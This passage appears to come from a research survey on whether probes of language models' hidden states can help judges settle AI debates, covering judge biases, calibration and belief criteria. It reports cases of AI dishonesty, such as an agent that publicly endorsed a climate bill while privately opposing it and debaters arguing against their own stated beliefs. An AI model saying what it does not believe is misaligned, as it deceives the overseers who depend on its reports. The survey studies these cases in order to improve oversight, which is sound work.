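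Across the eight collections, the probe gained more over the verdict when answer length alone was a better predictor of the label (rank correlation 0.90). The probe gained nothing on two other collections, where the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them. Debates often limit both sides to the same number of words, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments. A probe that mainly corrects a judge's bias toward long answers may therefore have little to correct in such debates.

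LLMBar also shows why the probe needs labels. The logit lens gives a verdict at every layer without any training, but on these pairs that verdict was wrong at every layer, and averaging across the layers gave an accuracy of only 0.461. There is therefore no sign that the right verdict appeared in a middle layer and was later lost. Erasing a direction tied to length removed the judges' bias towards long answers, but this alone didn't bring the verdicts closer to the human labels. The researchers do not claim that the judges used the information the probe recovered.

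With 256 labels, the probe averaged 0.682 over six judges and four collections. The judges' verdicts averaged 0.568, or 0.617 with a prompt to ignore length and position. In another test, with 3,349 labels and a judge of 24 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.753 on new pairs. The judge's verdict scored 0.700, and retraining the whole judge on the same labels lowered this to 0.659. But the researchers had not tuned the retraining, and most of the drop came from one collection about safety. With equal numbers of labels, LoRA, a lighter kind of retraining that trains a small set of added weights, raised average accuracy from 0.550 to 0.724, while the probe raised it to 0.634. Someone who has labels and can retrain the judge may therefore gain more by improving its stated verdict than by reading its hidden states, as Liu and colleagues also found for factual claims.

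Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, got the opposite result for retraining. In Google's Gemma 2 models, their supervised probes beat both LoRA and full retraining with the same number of examples. Their method uses contrast pairs, in which the prompt presents two texts and ends with a sentence such as "the more coherent summary is Choice", completed once with "1" and once with "2". They also fitted probes without labels, using the main axis of variation in the differences between the two completions. These probes agreed with the labels better than prompting did in every case except a very small model with half a billion parameters, even though the prompted models were given each pair in both orders.

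This success is compatible with the failure of the logit lens on LLMBar, because the logit lens reads hidden states only along the directions that the model uses for its output, while the main axis of variation can lie elsewhere. When Maiya and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, their probes also got worse, but they held up better than prompting.

Most of these tasks concern preference, not truth. The MT-Bench labels record which chatbot answer people preferred, and three of Maiya and colleagues' collections contain ratings of summaries and stories for qualities such as coherence. A probe that predicts such choices could score a popular falsehood above the truth if people like answers that repeat it. Their other three collections are common-sense tests with objective answers, such as which of two endings fits a story, and the label-free probes usually beat prompting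 there too. JudgeBench is closer to a factual dispute because its labels mark which answer is correct. On JudgeBench, Mukherjee and Sitaram's small probe scored 0.540, slightly below the 0.545 of the verdict averaged over both orders.

### Predicting a judge's mistakes

A probe can also estimate how reliable a judge's verdict is without changing it. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained linear probes on judges' hidden states to predict whether each verdict was correct. On questions with objective answers, the probes for every judge were better calibrated than all the alternatives tested. These questions test correctness more directly than the preference tasks do. But the judges had stated their uncertainty before giving a verdict, so the probes may have partly detected those statements.

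Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, predicted only whether a judge would reverse its verdict if the two answers swapped places. Their four judges, open models with up to 8 billion parameters, reversed between 31% and 50% of their verdicts on 534 JudgeBench pairs. Repeating the original order on a sample of 100 pairs changed no verdicts, so the reversals were not random variation. A probe on the hidden state just before the first verdict predicted reversals with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.85, depending on the judge. That was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than the AUROC of a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, its probabilities for the two verdicts, its choice and the lengths of the answers. The probes scored between 0.69 and 0.85 on MT-Bench without refitting.

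Labeling data for this probe takes no human effort, because running the judge in both orders shows whether its verdict changes. One could therefore fit the probe on claims that nobody has settled. But the probe predicts whether the verdict depends on order, which is only loosely connected with truth. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right 60% to 69% of the time, while when the verdict changed, the first one was right about half the time. For a single important dispute, running the judge twice is also simpler than fitting a probe.

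### Finding out what a debater would otherwise answer

When two copies of one model argue for opposite answers, one of them usually has to defend the answer the model would otherwise reject. If a judge could tell this from its arguments, the judge would not need a probe or a private question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked for signs of this in debates between four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questions were moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity, so there were no correct answers to check the judge's verdicts against.

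The researchers measured the debaters' beliefs from their stated answers. Each model answered 300 questions five times, and its most frequent answer to each was taken as its belief. The researchers then paraphrased the questions and dropped any that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145. They acknowledge that this method is relatively weak. It shows that an answer is stable, but not whether the model's hidden states represent it as true.

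All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had given earlier. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, leaned the same way as the debaters, which is plausible for models with similar training. Debaters would then win more often on the side they favour even if they argued both sides equally well. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge gave its most common verdict on a question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing, which suggests that it had leanings of its own.

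Even if the effect is real, it would be hard to use. The researchers had another model, GPT-5, compare the arguments each debater wrote for both sides of a question. It tended to rate the arguments against the debater's own earlier answer as clearer and more relevant, and it found more evidence in them. Debaters won more often on the side they favoured but wrote apparently better arguments for the other side. A judge who reads a single debate can't tell which side a debater favours from how persuasive or how well written the arguments seem.

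A debater's choice of side is no more informative. The researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's earlier answer, then let the model pick a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched without the description.

A judge can also question a debater in private instead of reading its hidden states. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) uses the term "private probe" for a question that an agent in a group discussion answers outside the chat. One version asks what the agent itself believes, and another asks what the group concluded. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) describes an agent that endorsed a climate bill in all five turns of a debate but opposed it off the record every time. The researchers chose this case because it was so clear, so it doesn't show how common such splits are. Private answers are still stated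 answers, and a model could give a false one.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, read the hidden states of agents in a discussion. They used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" An agent first answered alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Nobody mentioned Spain. If the agent's hidden states still point to "Spain" as it answers "Rome", they contain a step towards Madrid, the answer it has abandoned.

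To detect that step, Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, which converts a hidden state into a ranking of words that the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the original step appeared among the top 100 words and subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. Among agents that gave in to their peers, the difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in Gemma-4-E4B. Only 8% of the Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in, so the largest difference comes from few cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, where 90% gave in, the difference was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer.

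The researchers had to know which word to look for, so the Jacobian lens is not a truth probe. The hidden states also contained the step behind the peers' wrong answer, so finding "Spain" doesn't show that the agent still treats Madrid as correct. A more direct attempt to read the agent's own answer failed. In a multiple-choice test, a coordinator told agents which letter to report, regardless of their own answer. The agent's own letter never ranked first in 1,000 cases at a layer chosen in advance.

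### Probe readings in a debate

No published experiment appears to have given a debate judge probe readings of the debaters. Ni and Zou's discussions had no judge, and the probes on judges were tested without debaters. An experiment that gave a judge these readings would need a probe whose readings don't just reflect each debater's instructions, as some did in the access-flag game. It would also have to compare the probe readings with the debaters' private answers, because an improvement over the transcript alone would not show that the hidden states were needed.

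When a third model is used, the most relevant evidence comes from ordinary accuracy tests, in which no debate preceded the claim. A judge can approximate those conditions by giving the third model only the disputed claim. This prevents the debaters' advocacy from affecting the reading, but it also excludes any evidence they cite.

### How judges do without probes

A probe would be useful only if it improved on what a judge can learn from the debate itself, and how much a judge can learn varies widely. In the 2026 debates about scientific and technological developments, Carro and colleagues found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The table shows accuracy for five of the AI judges before and after reading the debates.

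| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma was right on nearly three-quarters of the claims before the debate but did no better than guessing afterwards, so its zero-shot answer was much better evidence than its verdict as a judge. Comparing the models with people is less straightforward because the researchers had arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold such a belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, so debate didn't correct the belief as it had for people.

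Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weak judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether the solution was correct and argued for its view. The judge then decided for itself. The researchers scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points, compared with hearing only the proposer, in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. The critic's opening speech accounted for almost all of the gain, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

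Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case where the judge did not check properly. The critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks, wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for 0, and rejected the objection. For that judge, the share of correct verdicts that involved real checking fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with this one.

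Five pairings are too few to establish these conditions, and the three successful pairings were also the most capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) similarly found that a judge's performance in debates on TruthfulQA rose with its general capability. If the conditions do hold, they matter for probe readings too. A probe that is no more accurate than the judge is of little use to the judge. A judge can also check an objection by running the program with an input of 0, but it has no comparable way to check a probe score of 0.1.

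### When the evidence conflicts

Most debate experiments make the judge pick a side, which doesn't suit claims with no settled answer. Allowing a non-committal verdict solves only part of the problem, because judges can still pick a side when the evidence is mixed. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave AI judges claims and evidence from a fact-checking dataset, with four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labelled this claim "conflicting evidence", but a panel of three judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

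On 150 claims labeled "conflicting evidence", four recent models acting as judges picked a side in 21% to 48% of cases, even though the prompt explained at length when to choose that verdict and included three worked examples. With a prompt that only listed the four verdicts, they picked a side in 59% to 64% of cases. They also picked a side on some claims labeled "not enough evidence".

Xu then asked the judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was two-sided. The two judges whose answers passed Xu's validity checks reported a conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side, and in less than 12% of the cases where picking a side had been correct. So a second question can recover information missing from the verdict, without access to hidden states.

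These figures depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu tried to check independently but could not finish. Some of the claims might reasonably count as refuted. The judges also read evidence selected by annotators, not speeches by advocates. Debaters with assigned sides will try to make every claim look two-sided, so a judge's report of conflicting evidence may mean less after a debate than it did in Xu's tests.

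## Weighing a probe reading against a stated answer

When a model answers that a disputed claim is true and a probe on the same model scores it as false, a judge has to decide how much to trust each. The judge needs to know more than their average accuracy, because the two methods may do well on different claims, and one of them may be nearly undecided on this one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied such disagreements in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both small and old by current standards. It used BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, each with the right answer and one wrong one) and CREAK (true and false assertions written by crowdworkers).

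The stated answer was whichever of the two options the model gave a higher probability. The probe was a logistic regression on a hidden state from the last layer, fitted to labelled training questions from the same dataset. The researchers also combined the two by averaging their probabilities:

$$p = \lambda\,p_{\text{probe}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{stated}}$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ using 500 more labelled examples per dataset.

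| Dataset | Model | Stated answer | Probe | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate than the stated answer in all six cases, by about one point on BoolQ and 12 to 21 points on CREAK. Combining the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six cases, by at most 1.9 points.

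### Three kinds of disagreement

Suppose a model's stated answer gives a probability of 0.95 to the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the probe gives the claim 0.45, Liu and colleagues call the disagreement confabulation, because the stated answer is confidently wrong and the probe's score is close to even. If the probe gives it 0.05, they call the disagreement "deception", because both scores are near an extreme and only the probe's is right. They use quotation marks because they define the category by the scores alone and make no claim about intentions. The third kind, heterogeneity, shows up only over many claims. The probe might be more accurate on geography and the stated answer more accurate on chemistry, in which case the probe is more accurate on average if there are more geography questions.

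On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe and the stated answer rarely disagreed with both highly confident, and when they did, the stated answer was correct nearly as often as the probe. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. Liu and colleagues conclude that the probes did better largely because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers. GPT-J's probe was well calibrated on all three datasets, while the model's stated probabilities were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. A judge who sees only two opposing verdicts could therefore easily mistake a probe's slight leaning for a firm contradiction.

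In this comparison, as in many later ones, only the probe had learned from labels. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs, its stated answers scored 6.9 points higher on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK than the probe on the original model, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. Before fine-tuning, its stated answers had trailed the probe by 12 points on CREAK.

### Later tests of the calibration explanation

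Apparently nobody has repeated the three-way count on recent models, but later work has tested the explanation behind it. In the closest test, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single edit that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe tested on argument structures absent from its training data classified 89.8% correctly.

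Most of the missing information was already in the model's output. Its preference for "yes" over "no" was stronger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. But the preference was too strong overall, and requiring a stronger one before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81.0%. The label-free correction that Burns and colleagues used, which makes half of the answers "yes", worked equally well because half of the conclusions were valid. In the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than the output's.

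The same fault may partly explain why stated answers on CREAK were barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per dataset and thought better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK. But a judge can't correct the cut-off once and reuse it everywhere. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a cut-off to one wording of the question, it gave 77% to 83% accuracy on wordings with a similar bias and 63% to 75% on wordings with a very different bias.

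*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also found that recalibration removes much of the probes' advantage. After recalibration, confidence signals based on the model's output generally had lower calibration error than the probes. A linear probe still had the best Brier score. This score is the average squared gap between a score and the outcome (1 or 0), so it depends on ranking as well as calibration.

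A probe's advantage over stated confidence can go beyond better calibration. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe fitted to trivia questions had a calibration error of 0.014 on a different set of factual questions, compared with 0.529 for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. The probe also ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812, and no rescaling of the stated confidence could close that ranking gap.

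How often each type of disagreement appears also depends on the cut-off researchers use for "confident". *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers, using a cut-off of 0.5. It found 90 cases of low stated confidence with high agreement and 9 of high stated confidence with low agreement. This imbalance was mostly an artefact of the cut-off, because in eight of nine groups of questions the recalibrated stated confidence never went above 0.5. The average difference between the two signals was close to zero.

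### A worked dispute

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model's stated answer is that a claim is true, and its answers on similar claims are right 70% of the time. A probe classifies the claim as false, and it is right 85% of the time. The example assumes that true and false claims are equally common, that each method is equally accurate on both, and that the two methods' errors are independent.

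The model says "true" about 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so its answer multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.70/0.30. The probe says "false" about 15% of true claims and 85% of false ones, so it multiplies them by 0.15/0.85:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.70}{0.30}\times\frac{0.15}{0.85}\approx 0.41$$

Odds of 0.41 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.41/1.41, or 0.29. The judge should lean towards "false", but with much less confidence than the probe's 85% suggests.

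Now suppose the probe is right only 55% of the time on this topic. Its factor becomes 0.45/0.55, the odds rise to 1.91, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.66. The same two readings now make the claim more likely true than false. With even starting odds, the result always matches the reading from the more accurate method, so it changes when the probe's accuracy drops below 70%. Other evidence can also change the result. If documents had already made the claim three times as likely to be true as false, the two readings would put the probability that it is true at 0.55, even at the probe's original accuracy.

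The 85% is an average over firm and hesitant readings. If the probe is calibrated on balanced claims, the judge can instead use its score for the particular claim. A score of 0.45 gives a factor of 0.45/0.55, the same as for a probe that is right 55% of the time, so the stated answer outweighs the probe. This matters because many of the disagreements Liu and colleagues found involved a hesitant probe. The judge can also use the model's stated probability for the claim, if that is calibrated too.

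### When the two methods share errors

A probe reads the same model that produces the stated answer, so their errors are probably not independent. Suppose the overall accuracies are the same as before, but both methods are right on 68% of claims. Then only the probe is right on 17%, only the stated answer is right on 2%, and both are wrong on 13%. The two disagree on 19% of claims, and the probe is right in 89% of those cases (0.17/0.19). The probability that the disputed claim is true drops from 0.29 under independence to 0.11.

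It may seem odd that shared errors should strengthen the probe's case. The probe is more accurate by 15 percentage points, and that entire lead must come from claims on which the methods disagree. The fewer disagreements there are, the more lopsided they must be. If $a_p$ and $a_s$ are the accuracies of the probe and the stated answer, and $d$ is the share of claims on which they disagree, then

$$P(\text{probe right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_p - a_s}{2d}$$

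A judge can measure $d$ without any labels by running both methods on a batch of disputed claims. The accuracies still require labels.

Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence. If the errors were independent, a verdict both methods agreed on would be right 93% of the time. In the second example it is right 84% of the time, slightly less than the probe's 85% overall, so a matching stated answer adds no support to the probe's reading.

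Two studies allow a comparison with real models. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B decide whether answers to science questions met particular grading criteria, and compared its verdicts with a probe's on 4,518 decisions. The shares for the 4-billion-parameter model of Villuri and colleagues can be calculated from the published figures. The model was wrong on 82 of 1,200 conclusions, the probe was right on 63.4% of those 82, and the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%.

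| Outcome | Xie and colleagues | Villuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 51.3% | 90.7% |
| Only the probe right | 33.0% | 4.3% |
| Only the stated answer right | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Both wrong | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Probe right when they disagree | 81% | 63% |

In the first study, both methods were wrong on close to 6.4% of decisions, the rate expected if their errors were independent. In the second, both were wrong on about 30 conclusions, when independent errors would have produced about 4. A likely reason for the difference is that the smaller model's errors were mostly unwarranted "yes" verdicts, a bias that its probe didn't share. The 4-billion-parameter model had little such bias, so its remaining errors were probably on hard conclusions that its probe also tended to get wrong.

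*Legible Failures* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested probes only on cases where a model had chosen a wrong answer, and where random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Across 14 models, the median probe found the right answer 29% of the time, which is better than guessing. But a judge who knew that the model was wrong would still usually get a wrong answer from the probe.

The dependence between a probe's reading and the stated answer may also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe after a model's first answer and left the probe unchanged as the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. A probe applied late in a debate may likewise reflect the position the debater has settled on.

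A judge who measures the overlap between a probe and stated answers should do so within one topic, because both can score easy topics high and hard topics low without agreeing on individual claims. In *Measurement Validity*, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe was 0.086. It rose to 0.83 after the researchers recalibrated both signals separately for each model and type of question, but mostly because some groups of questions were harder than others.

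### Errors that favour one answer

The formula averages over both directions of disagreement, which is misleading if a method favours one answer. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the model wrongly answered "yes" in 33.7% of all decisions and wrongly answered "no" in 4.2%.

Suppose the model in the worked dispute gets its 70% accuracy by saying "true" about 95% of true claims and 55% of false ones. An answer of "true" then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.7, while an answer of "false" divides them by 9. If the model says "true" and the 85% probe says "false", the claim is true with probability 0.23. If the model says "false" and the probe says "true", the probability is 0.39, so the judge should side with the model even though the probe is more accurate on average. A judge therefore needs two error rates for each method, one for true claims and one for false ones.

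### What a judge may lack

The calculation is easy once the judge has the accuracies, but these have to be measured on claims like the disputed one. A probe may transfer badly to a new subject, a stated answer may repeat a popular misconception, and a normative claim may have no accuracy to measure. Even with suitable claims, small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If a probe is right on 17 of 20 settled claims, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%, a range that includes the 70% at which the conclusion in the example reverses. If it is right on 85 of 100, the range is about 77% to 91%. Claims on which capable systems disagree are probably harder than settled ones, so even the estimate from 100 claims may be too high.

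The probe's accuracy must also be measured on rival answers to the same question, since that is what a dispute usually concerns. Most tests mix answers to many questions. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the probe predicted well which questions a model could answer, but it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question only 65% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 64% for Ministral-3-8B. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote among the samples. If the judge uses 65% instead of 85% in the worked dispute, the stated answer outweighs the probe reading, and the probability that the claim is true is 0.56.

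Gekhman and colleagues reported better results for probes in *Inside-Out*, where the probe ranked answers to the same question more accurately than any score from the model's output in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The position of the probe may explain some of the difference, since the weaker probe read the hidden state just before the final answer. But the probe's average relative lead in *Inside-Out* also varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so a judge can't apply a figure measured on one model to another.

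Labels are a further problem when the disputants have a stake in them. Xie and colleagues fitted and tested their probe on labels from GPT-4o. In a similar dataset, a person agreed with GPT-4o on about 91% of decisions and disagreed more on matters such as completeness and clarity than on facts. Such labels may be good enough for ranking answers, but if GPT-4o were one of the disputants, its opponent could fairly object to them. The judge could ask both sides to accept a list of settled claims before anyone sees the probe's readings. This would be easier for world capitals than for a politically charged subject, where the disputants may disagree about which claims are settled.

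Poor labelling can also make probes appear to have an advantage. When Villuri and colleagues used keywords to label written conclusions as correct or incorrect, probes seemed to predict correctness well, even on new argument structures. But a classifier that saw only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, did slightly better.

A judge may also have access to only one disputant's hidden states. The judge can still assess the claim with a probe on a third model, but that probe gives little evidence about what the other disputant represents as true.

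If the judge can probe both disputants, the two probes' scores may not be comparable. Suppose one probe gives its model's claim 0.8, and claims with that score on that probe are true 60% of the time. The other probe gives the rival claim 0.6, and claims with that score on that probe are true 75% of the time. The lower score is then the stronger evidence. The judge can use one set of settled claims to measure how often each score is right, but those rates may not hold for another subject. The trivia probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* still ranked answers to mathematics problems better than chance, but its scores could no longer be read as probabilities.

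Telling a model to check its answer again may not help when a probe disagrees with that answer. Goel and colleagues tried this when a probe signalled an error in multi-step arithmetic, and the model changed correct answers to wrong ones about as often as it fixed wrong ones. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one whose probe score least suggested an error worked better on Llama-3.1-8B. It fixed four wrong answers and made no correct ones wrong, though this is a very small number of cases.

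Finally, training a model against a probe can weaken the probe, so a record of accuracy from before such training may no longer apply.

### What a reading is evidence of

A judge can use a probe reading as evidence about the claim, or as evidence that a debater doesn't believe what it is arguing. The second use requires more, because the probe must be detecting something that counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

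Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on claims where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. It matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting an unknown language, where an interpreter would start with sentences about whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. The test claims must have known answers. This excludes claims such as "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though people would most like to know what a model believes about claims like these.

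On settled claims, truth also coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists. A probe that tracked scientific acceptance could pass every accuracy test on settled claims and still score a correct but unaccepted hypothesis as false. Truth and acceptance often differ on disputed claims.

Coherence means that a probe's readings are logically consistent and don't change when the same claim is put in different words. A judge can test this on the disputed claim itself, without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. A probe that gives high scores to both Sydney and Canberra as Australia's capital is unreliable on that dispute. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, since a probe that tracks what most people believe,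 rather than what is true, can also be coherent.

Uniformity means that one way of reading truth works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for a practical reason. If a model tracked truth differently in every domain, people would have no way to read its view on a new one. A judge relies on uniformity when using a probe's record on settled claims to estimate its accuracy on a disputed one.

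Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. In one hypothetical example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. Researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead. This change would be evidence that the representation guided the advice. Such tests are harder to interpret when nobody knows what the model is trying to do, because accurate beliefs help a deceptive model as well as an honest one.

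A probe that has been accurate in the past provides evidence about a claim even without proof that the model uses the information the probe reads. But a judge who wants to conclude that a debater is arguing against its own belief has to show that the debater has that belief, and the probe's accuracy alone can't show this. A reading could also meet all four criteria and still be poor evidence about a claim if the model is misinformed about it.

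Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs should also remain stable through a conversation. This matters in a debate because a probe reading taken before the opening speeches may differ from one taken after the last speech.
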